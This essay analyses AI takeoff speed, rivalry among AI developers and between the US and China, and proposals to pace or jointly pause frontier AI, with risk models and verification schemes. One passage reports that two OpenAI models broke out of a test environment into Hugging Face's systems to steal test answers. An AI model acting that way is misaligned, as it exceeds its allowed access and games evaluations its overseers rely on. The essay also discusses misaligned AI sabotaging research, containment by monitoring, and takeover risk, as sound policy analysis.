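The leading company's nearest rival is usually another American company with closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with 166 points, was closer to the top than any Google model since February. A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI had found in May that an eight-point gap corresponded to about four months, so by that measure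 the three American companies were within about four months of each other.

So far, gradual progress has left several developers with comparable AI, as the premise predicts. But these comparisons cover only models that companies have released. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" early in takeoff. If they did, public scores could make developers look evenly matched long after one had pulled ahead.

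### Whether AI research is widening the leads

A leader would be most likely to pull away if its AI sped up its own research and it kept the benefits to itself. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for such a speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

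This comparison is between Anthropic and its own past, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic is leaving its rivals behind. If its rivals were still progressing at the old speed, Anthropic would gain a month of normal progress on them every month, and the gap would be obvious within half a year. If everyone had sped up equally because of public research, the gaps in calendar time should have shrunk. If each developer had sped up through its own AI but followed the leader's path with the same delay as before, the gaps in time would stay the same while the gaps in capability doubled. Open-weight models have stayed roughly three to four months behind on general tests, which fits this last case best, but the measurements are too rough to rule out the others.

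Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is the kind of secrecy Kokotajlo had in mind. The removal suggests that Anthropic thinks at least some of its speed-up comes from methods its rivals don't have.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, said in an interview reported by *The News International* that recursive self-improvement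 (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements may not conflict. AI can do a large share of the research without speeding up progress if the remaining problems are also getting harder. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing changes too recent for the October report. Either way, Google was catching up on public tests while it saw no speed-up from AI, which suggests that money and chips can still make up for a rival's better research tools.

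### How sharing between developers affects takeoff speed

So far the question has been how the speed of takeoff affects the number of leading developers. The developers, and the amount they learn from each other, can also affect the speed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI research as a loop in which better AI makes further research more productive, while the remaining problems become harder. The outcome depends on a ratio:

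R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. R is like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. The effects of a small improvement grow from one round of development to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Even when they fade, people and chips may still produce rapid progress.

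When there are several developers, an improvement at one can also help the others. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement at the same company and 0.4 at the other. If the companies learn nothing from each other, the effect shrinks from 1 to 0.7 and then to 0.49. If they do learn from each other, the total effect grows from 1 to 1.1 and then to 1.21, so together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone.

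Burtsev compares three scenarios. In the first, companies share very little and the leader's R is exactly 1 at the start. In the second, every developer's own R is below 1, but the developers share a great deal. In the third, rival blocs invest more and learn from each other slowly and unevenly.

| Scenario | Research effort | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
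| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 8.97 | 4.45 |

Burtsev chose most of the numbers for illustration and set the basic pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 if AI gave no help with research, so the dates aren't forecasts. The comparison between the two scenarios is more useful. Takeoff is less than half as long in the open ecosystem as in the closed laboratories, even though the open ecosystem has less research effort and a longer delay before improvements feed back into research (six months instead of about three and a half). Both scenarios have three developers, so the shorter takeoff comes from sharing, not from more competitors. In this model, more competitors would speed up progress only if they added effort or ideas that others could use.

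A gradual takeoff does not necessarily leave more developers with comparable AI. It gives followers more time, but how well they can use it depends largely on how ideas spread between developers. In Burtsev's model, this spread also makes takeoff faster. When closed laboratories keep their ideas to themselves, takeoff is slowest and the gap between developers gradually widens. If developers share ideas openly, both dangers could arise at once, with many developers nearly equal and little time to respond.

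Secrecy looks better here than it usually does in debates about AI, since it might slow takeoff and reduce the number of close rivals. But it also makes the leading developer harder to supervise. By removing material from METR's assessment, Anthropic may have kept useful methods from its competitors, but it also prevented everyone else from seeing the evidence.

### A gradual takeoff with few leaders

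If competition among many developers is dangerous, governments could try to keep takeoff gradual while limiting who can take part. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends something like this for competition between countries. It argues that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. To achieve this, it recommends stronger controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and action against distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

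Part of Anthropic's argument is that if Chinese companies are level or only slightly behind, companies on both sides would release models sooner and with less testing, and governments would avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also points to weaker safety practices in China, where only 3 of 13 leading developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When tested with a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

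A lead of this size would be much larger than the current one. Anthropic describes American models as at least several months ahead, and the AI Futures Project estimated four to eight months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Two months later, the newsletter Interconnects estimated that Kimi K3 had cut the general gap from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

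Unequal access to chips is the best reason to think the lead could grow. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Anthropic argues that companies with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that this advantage will increase as AI does more of the research. Kokotajlo listed these same snowball effects, along with lobbying for restrictions on competitors. The policies Anthropic recommends would restrict some of its own competitors, so it has a commercial interest in them. That is a reason to check its argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

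The plan would probably ease competition less than it first appears, because the lead would belong to a country and much of the pressure to hurry comes from companies inside it. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, several American companies are still at the frontier, so one that paused for testing would lose ground to the others however far behind China was. The lead would help mainly by making it easier for the American government to slow all the companies down, because officials could no longer say that any delay would put China ahead.

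A lead can let defenders use a powerful model first, but they still have to get their fixes to users in time. Anthropic writes that Firefox's developers, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Six months later, in a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

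The same lead would concentrate power. At ten times normal speed, a lead of 12 to 24 months covers 10 to 20 years of ordinary progress. At 15 times, a 24-month lead covers 30 years, which Kokotajlo thought would be enough to conquer the world. Anthropic wants the leading countries to use their advantage to set rules and deter attacks, and it expects democracies to use it better than the Chinese Communist Party would. Its main worry about China is that AI could remove the need rulers have always had for large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression. AI could do the same for an elected government, or for a company that had gained control of one. The plan relies on courts, elections and public opinion staying strong enough to restrain whoever holds the lead.

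It is also uncertain whether the leader could dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI might give its owner control over countries with today's AI, but doubt that it would give control over a country whose AI was only slightly weaker. If AI develops through many small steps, a country might need to be at step 30 while its rivals are at step 15 to dominate them. Even a large advantage in software might not translate quickly into military power, since armies also need many drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture.

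Followers could act before the gap became that large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five can resist the most determined attack by a powerful state. A rival that stole the leader's model would close most of the gap at once if it had people who could use and improve the model. The rival would still need chips to run the model, so a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power might have equally good AI but far fewer copies. A government that expected to fall permanently behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres or even bomb them, and it would have more reason to do so the more decisive the coming lead seemed.

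A developer can also win the race but lose control of its own AI. A person, company or country has a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls the system that provides it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that letting AI rapidly improve AI is the quickest way to gain a huge lead, but also one of the most likely ways to lose control. They don't consider any of these objections conclusive, and better security could weaken the ones about theft and sabotage. The objection about control is harder to avoid, because the leader has to go slowly enough to check its systems.

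A country gets little safety from a lead unless it uses some of it to go slowly, which shrinks the lead. If a country is 12 months ahead and its companies spend six months testing while its rival continues at full speed, it loses about half its lead, and possibly more if the rival is learning from published research or stolen models.

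## One country slows down while its rival continues

A country that leads in AI can use part of its lead to slow down, but only until its rival catches up. This became a practical question in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI also supported the idea as a company. It said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

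The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down, not a pause. They were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. Shortly before the statement, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test.

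Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the companies wanted help because many of their leaders thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but none could risk slowing down alone. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories thought countries faced the same problem. The American government could solve it among its own companies by holding them all to one rule, but China would still be free to continue.

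Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) pointed out that "pacing" could also mean almost any policy. Their report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, proposed a conditional version. Officials would first work out which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff into serving customers or making the research safer. Even under this policy, AI might still improve much faster than it does now.

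### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposals in August 2026, in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group had spent less than a week on them and called them tentative. Its four options differ in how much outsiders would have to judge.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors could easily verify this, because any chip not serving customers would have to sit idle. Companies could still generate training data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The group regards this pause as a stopgap until officials have rules under which training can resume.

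Minimum compute shares would let the country resume AI development slowly. In the group's example, each company gives at least 70% of its compute to customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, so that inspectors wouldn't need to tell safety research from capability research. A company that secretly used the safety share for capability research would pay for all of that research but share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

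A third option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This weakens the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up work on the next AI, so it slows progress most if that loop is strong. It also delays when a misaligned system could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. The public would probably have access to new models before the companies' own researchers did.

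The group's favourite option, if governments could do it well, is a cap on assessed risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. Companies could move quickly when that was safe, and they would have a reason to choose safer designs even if these were less efficient. But assessors would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, while companies pressed them for a low figure. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The proposed cap is extremely permissive compared with limits in other industries, such as American aviation, where the rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

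The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models and using American algorithms, so they would then have less to copy. The group thought this left enough time for a useful slowdown, and American companies could speed up again if China came too close. China might also slow down by choice, since its government has reasons to want AI developed safely.

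### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Gan built these estimates into a model of a leader and a follower. In its simplest form, the follower's speed is

a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full model, a grows as the follower gets more chips and better AI.

Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. The follower's own research closes the same amount of the gap every month, but diffusion closes a fixed fraction of whatever remains, so it contributes less and less. The follower catches up after

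T\* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), with u = δG₀/a

months. The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind, and its catch-up time is longer than this lead by a factor of

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, the factor is 2 and u is about 3.9, so four fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The follower closes the first half of the gap in a little under four months and takes another eight to close the second half. When it catches up, it is moving at about a fifth of its former speed. American companies that slowed down would therefore slow Chinese companies too, as the AI Futures Project claimed.

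Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. Gan inferred the share from the Project's two estimates, which are judgments, and he calls his inputs illustrative. The result is also sensitive to those inputs, with diffusion supplying 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

In the full model, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed when their AI is equally capable. This may be too low for China. The United States has about seven times as much computing power, so under the model's square-root rule, Chinese researchers who used their chips equally well would work at about 37% of American speed. Interpolating between Gan's results for stronger followers gives a catch-up time of about eight months instead of twelve.

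A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it moves at a steady speed ν, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ, so the follower never overtakes a leader that moves faster than the follower's own research. In the example with a six-month lead, the leader could run at half speed indefinitely and stay ahead, but its rival's catch-up time would fall from twelve months to under seven. The leader would then have much less time to deal with an emergency or a failed safety test.

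### How slowing late can raise the total risk

Gan used the full model to compare rules for the leader while the follower continues at full speed. At full speed, takeoff again lasts 18 months, and the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader normally does. Two of the rules lower the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe, from 75% to 65% with a risk cap and to 68% with a lag on research models. But the probability that either country causes one rises from 80% in a full-speed race to 97% with the cap and 87% with the lag.

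| What the leader does | Risk from either country | Part from leader | Part from follower | Shortest catch-up time | Risk if both takeoffs run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 9.9 months | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 0 | 94% |
| Gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 4.5 months | 86% |
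| Keeps its pace but moves compute from customers to safety (25% in total) | 57% | 41% | 16% | 9.9 months | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | Follower overtakes | 96% |
| Uses older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 3.9 months | 97% |
| Stays under a monthly risk cap | 97% | 49% | 47% | 1.5 months | 99% |

The cap does badly because it slows the leader only when its AI is already dangerous. At full speed, the leader would first exceed the cap around month 13, about a third of the way through the capability range. Without the cap, it would finish the remaining two thirds in five months, but under the cap this can take 17 months. The follower keeps going, and at one point it could catch up within six weeks if the leader stopped.

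The follower also arrives with much less safety knowledge. If it has covered nine tenths of the capability range by month 30, then on Gan's numbers just running its AI would carry nearly a 40% chance of catastrophe each month, compared with about 5% for a leader at its cap. The leader's caution makes its own AI safer, but it also gives the follower months with a far more dangerous system.

If the leader limits capability research to a fixed share of its compute, most of the delay comes earlier in takeoff. With a 5% share, as in the AI Futures Project's example, the leader moves at about a third of its normal speed from the beginning. Takeoff then lasts about 33 months, but the leader spends only about four of them in the upper half of the capability range, compared with about three at full speed. Nearly all the extra months come while both countries still have fairly weak AI.

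Slowing down further doesn't always help. If the leader cuts its capability research to 0.85% of compute, it barely stays ahead, and takeoff lasts 47 months. Its own part of the risk falls to 4%, but the follower's rises to 64%.

The early pause does best in Gan's main comparison, even though the follower has caught up by the end of the pause. It works because the leader's own research is still much stronger, so when the leader restarts with four times the compute it had a year earlier, it quickly pulls away. If China's own research is closer to what its chip supply suggests, the restart could instead become a race between near equals, both with a compute overhang.

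The risk also depends on what companies do during a pause. A year in which all compute serves customers leaves the risk at 71%, compared with 29% for a year of safety research at the start. Some of this difference may come from timing, because Gan's paper on risk ceilings starts the customer-only pause in month 10. Without slowing down or losing any of its lead, a leader could lower the risk to 57% by moving compute from customers to safety research.

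These results don't rule out every version of a cap or a lag. The same paper uses a 21-month lag, chosen to shorten the lead by at most a year, while the AI Futures Project suggested nine months, which would delay the leader less. The Project also said that officials could loosen the risk cap if China accelerated, whereas Gan's cap stays fixed and covers only the danger from the leader. Assessors who included the danger from a rival would sometimes tell the leader to speed up, but they would need to estimate risk inside Chinese companies that might not let them in.

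The size of the risk is also very uncertain. Gan notes that Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, while surveys of AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10% for comparable outcomes. Starting from the 25% estimate, a full-speed race between the two countries carries a 28% risk. The ranking also assumes that the follower never reacts to the leader's actions.

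The results depend most on the assumption that the danger ends when one country completes takeoff, perhaps because it can then use its AI to make the other country's safe. Gan assumes this in most of his comparisons. If each country instead has to get through its own takeoff, none of the rules in the table brings the risk below 86%. The risk then depends heavily on the follower's safety practices. If the leader puts 7.7% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, the risk is 90%. It falls to 51% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 35% if the follower learns at its usual pace but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

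This is a good reason to publish safety research, as companies would have to do under the AI Futures Project's compute shares. Chinese developers could then use it too. But some of this research would help them build more capable AI, so publishing it could also help them catch up sooner.

### When a month of delay is worth most

The AI Futures Project acknowledged that fixed shares cause most of the delay while AI capability is low, and called this "the opposite of what we want". It preferred to slow down late, because mistakes are more dangerous then and stronger AI can help with safety research. Smarter systems might also help governments design better institutions.

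In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reached a similar conclusion, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress moderately until AGI exists, then very rapidly for some weeks or months, because researchers can test the system itself and get its help. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year and then slow down. In many of his calculations, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years after building AGI and before fully deploying it. In some, it is even worth reaching AGI sooner to get to those productive months.

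Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure ageing, so he regards long delays as very harmful. Someone who also cares about future generations would usually accept longer delays, but could still prefer a late pause if safety research does become so much more productive. Bostrom chose the rates of progress in his model to illustrate this possibility, and nobody has measured them.

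Even without a rival, an early pause usually did best in Gan's calculations, and his formula for the value of a month shows what the disagreement is about. If development afterwards follows the same path as before, a short pause saves

mA − w

of risk per month. Here A is all the risk still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the risk of spending that month with the current system. (Risk here is the monthly danger added up over time, so a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to 1.39.) At the start of takeoff A is 1.39, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, which makes a month worth about 0.117. As takeoff proceeds, A shrinks and w grows, and by month 16 waiting does more harm than good. Bostrom's argument for a late pause amounts to saying that m rises steeply once AGI exists. If it rises enough, it can outweigh the other two changes.

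Slowing down has another drawback when there is a rival, because the rival's AI also creates danger during every month the leader waits. This danger is tiny early in takeoff, when both countries have fairly weak systems, but it can be enormous near the end. The leader's safety research doesn't reduce it unless the follower uses the results. Slowing down just before the most dangerous systems might therefore be right for a single developer, but it could increase the total risk if a rival is close behind.

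Bostrom's timing calculations don't include a rival, but he discusses competition separately. He likes the idea of a leading developer "burning" its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He also warns that close competition leaves less time for such precautions. His late pause suits a developer that reaches AGI well ahead of everyone else, or one whose rivals agree to stop too.

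A longer takeoff complicates the case for slowing down immediately. When Gan doubled the takeoff's normal length to 36 months, the leader did best by starting its pause just before month 15, which left a 49% risk. That is still early in terms of capability, which rises so slowly at first in this model that the leader has covered only about 8% of the range by then.

Political risks could favour either slowing down early or waiting. The AI Futures Project wants to begin aggressive pacing around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, though some of its members would start now. Their median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They worry that a government that plans to wait for a milestone may change its mind, or may take so long to agree that companies have reached it that more dangerous systems already exist. Bostrom worries that people will pause too early, see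 no benefit and refuse to pause again when it matters. The Project recommends a small trial of the rules, with 5 to 20% of compute reserved for safety research. A trial would help with the risk that the government backs out or acts too late, and would do little harm if Bostrom's worry proved correct.

### Whether slowing down could widen the lead

The AI Futures Project argued that if American companies raced to build superhuman AI with their present security, China might steal it almost immediately. If the companies instead slowed down and improved their security as fast as possible, they might have a larger lead over China when they built it.

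In the simple version of Gan's model, if a leader with a six-month lead drops to half speed, its rival's catch-up time falls from twelve months to under seven. If better security also halves diffusion, the catch-up time eventually settles at almost 14 months. Diffusion has to fall by about 44% for the leader to end up no worse off.

But a leader that halved diffusion and kept going at full speed would eventually have a catch-up time of 24 months. The wider lead comes from better security, because slowing down by itself shrinks the lead. The Project's argument therefore depends on security taking time to build. If companies need two years to secure their models and would reach dangerous capabilities in one year at full speed, going at half speed lets them finish the security work in time. The argument fails if they would do that work just as quickly while racing, or would neglect it during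 a slowdown.

In the full model, Gan found that if diffusion were halved at the start, China would take 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. The leader could then pause for about 15 months, and the risk after the pause would be 18% instead of 29%. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, for instance with chip controls, would help less and leave the risk at 24%. He didn't include the cost of either policy or ask whether a government could carry it out.

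Fist and colleagues recommended both kinds of policy. They wanted chip controls and action against distillation, which Anthropic also favours, as well as security standards that officials would first test in a government facility. Halving diffusion would still be hard, because a company that sells its models can't keep everything about them secret.

The AI Futures Project thought that the United States could gain only about a year by slowing down alone, even with some improvement in security. An agreement with China could gain several years, perhaps decades. American rules might make an agreement easier to reach, because officials would already have experience with inspections and could offer to relax or tighten their limits in response to China's.

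## A verified pause between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies slowed down alone, China would catch up in about a year. If both countries agreed to slow down together, they could take much longer. The project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes such an agreement year by year. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

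### From the agreement to the restart

The United States and China sign the agreement in 2029. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, both countries declare their computing power and stop all new training while they negotiate rules. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build the models. In 2035 the ceiling reaches the level of top human experts and stays there for five years.

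Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the choice of level in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). AI at that level would be close enough to today's systems that existing alignment methods might mostly work. If those methods failed, guards and monitoring could probably still contain the AI, which wouldn't be true of a superintelligence. Researchers could then put billions of expert-level AIs to work on alignment.

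The pause isn't meant to last for many decades, mainly because treaties break down. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A hidden project might also succeed eventually, and better chips and algorithms could one day let a university laboratory train dangerous AI. But the countries could extend the pause past 2040 if researchers hadn't solved alignment by then.

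Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, discussed the plan in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thought that even if they did, there was roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He also said he would now reorder the plan so that the United States regulated its own companies first and then invited China to match it.

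### How each country would check the other

Under the plan, neither government would have to trust the other, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a licensed data centre. They could find most existing chips by checking sales records and the power use of large data centres. The authors estimate that the two countries could account for 98.5% of existing chips.

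Each country would let the other's inspectors into its licensed data centres to install monitoring equipment. *Introducing Plan A* says engineers could have this equipment ready in one or two years. Kokotajlo estimated that the first hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and that it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Companies would also have to publish nearly everything they did in their research data centres, including training methods and live logs of activity. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers public logs to monthly visits from auditors, because a company could break the rules between visits or pass off dangerous work as alignment research. Public logs could also be read by rival companies, which understand the work better than most officials and would have a strong reason to report violations.

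A country could still hide the last 1.5% of its chips and use them for a secret project, but that project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, according to the paper's calculations. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could get there in two years should expect the big companies to get there within months without an agreement. This is a good reply to people who would rather race. But the open projects pause between 2035 and 2040 while a hidden one can continue, so a long pause reduces the safety margin.

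A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that open research could make inspections of large data centres largely ineffective. The commenter said AI has advanced mainly because researchers gave their ideas away, and if they continued to, someone might publish an algorithm that could run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict publication and station officials in each other's laboratories. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, either could run it in secret.

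According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, sudden design improvements that work with so little compute seem to be rare. That is reassuring for any one year, but less so for a decade in which researchers everywhere can read the best current work.

### Unused compute and hostage data centres

The agreement limits how capable AI becomes but lets countries keep building data centres. The extra compute is meant for economic growth and safety. If a safer design needs ten times as much compute, developers can have it after a year or two of construction. But if the agreement collapsed, they could use the same compute to race. In Kokotajlo's example, companies that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033.

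In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how much the scenario's growth in compute would speed up takeoff. The world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He uses the scenario authors' estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, a takeoff driven by AI that improves AI, about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, it would last about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040. Under either assumption, takeoff would speed up far more than it does after a 12-month pause in Gan's model.

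A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a company has, so nobody could do a year of research in a day. This probably rules out the shortest figures, but a takeoff of a few weeks would still be over before most governments could respond.

To prevent this, the authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement. New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. In case someone found a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side could send troops to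 seize the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. Kokotajlo expects the staff would wreck the chips first to keep them from the enemy. Both countries would then have roughly the compute they had before the agreement.

Destroying the data centres is meant to badly damage the economy of the country that does it, so that no government would do it over a tariff dispute. Kokotajlo imagined a Chinese company working on AI that learns continuously on the job, which might make existing alignment methods fail. The Americans would see this in the public logs and ask Chinese regulators to stop it. If the regulators refused, the Americans would try ordinary diplomatic pressure, and would destroy the data centres only if they feared something even worse than the economic damage.

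Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already described a similar form of deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. Under Plan A, countries would agree in advance to put their data centres where a rival could easily destroy them.

### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Davidson's main objection is to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from attacking, but under Plan A it might stop a country from punishing a cheat. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would lose its own. It might also gain little, since the Americans could already have copied their improved models to another site.

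Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough either. By the 2030s a country could quickly rebuild them with its chip factories and billions of robots, so its rival would have to destroy those too. Davidson thinks that would mean destroying most of the physical economy, and he doubts that any government would do it.

Kokotajlo accepted that a government might hold back. He described a future in which researchers have made real progress on alignment, an American company says it can now build superintelligence safely, and other countries aren't frightened enough to stop it. He argued that this would still be better than racing today, because everyone would have had years to examine the company's case, and countries that expected to be conquered would act. This reply is fair if governments judge the risk roughly correctly. But Kokotajlo worries most that regulators under the plan will approve something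 dangerous, and being able to destroy compute doesn't help if nobody recognises the danger.

A government would also have to act very quickly. In the Forethought piece, Davidson warns that a delay of a few days could be fatal if takeoff lasts only weeks, and that a country that cheated could fly in troops to defend its data centres. He suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres, and perhaps letting AI systems bomb a cheating country's data centres without human approval. Automated bombing would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then set it off, as in Critch's flash war.

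Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that data centres built to be easy to destroy would tempt each side to strike first, or to use its own data centres while it still could. Nuclear weapons create less of this pressure because some would survive a first strike, so a country that fears an attack can wait. Friedman adds that a third power would make the arrangement harder still. If China could reach some of Europe's data centres but the United States could not, Americans would have to rely on China to punish Europe for cheating.

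Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that agreement collapsed, countries would need time to build more compute. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable plan but preferred his own. He argued that people can't uninvent an algorithm, and that new designs are more likely than bigger versions of old ones to break alignment methods. Developers with little spare compute also couldn't use safer but less efficient designs, and secret projects could steal better software more easily than they could steal a data centre.

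Davidson answered that governments can add chips later if the software route looks dangerous, but would find it very hard to persuade anyone to destroy existing chips. That is a strong reason to start by limiting hardware while nobody knows whether inspectors can detect cheating within days. Others would stop AI development altogether, an option called Plan S. Kokotajlo mainly worries that such a ban would eventually fail and progress would resume at full speed.

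### The temptation to cheat and the time to respond

Gan examined a simpler agreement that doesn't involve destroying compute, in which a country punishes cheating only by restarting its own research. A leader and a follower, six months apart, both stop capability research at the start of takeoff and continue safety research. In his model, a 12-month joint pause lowers the risk of a catastrophe from either country from 80% to 27%. This is only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone, but the leader can't pause alone for longer than a year without being overtaken. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3%. These figures again assume that the danger ends when one country completes takeoff. If it ends only when both do, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

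Each country would still like to cheat while the other complies. Gan assigns a payoff of 3.2 to cheating successfully, 2.5 to a joint pause, 1.0 to an open race, and 0.6 to waiting while the other country races. If inspectors detect the cheating in time, the other country resumes development, and the cheater gets only 1.0, as in an open race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

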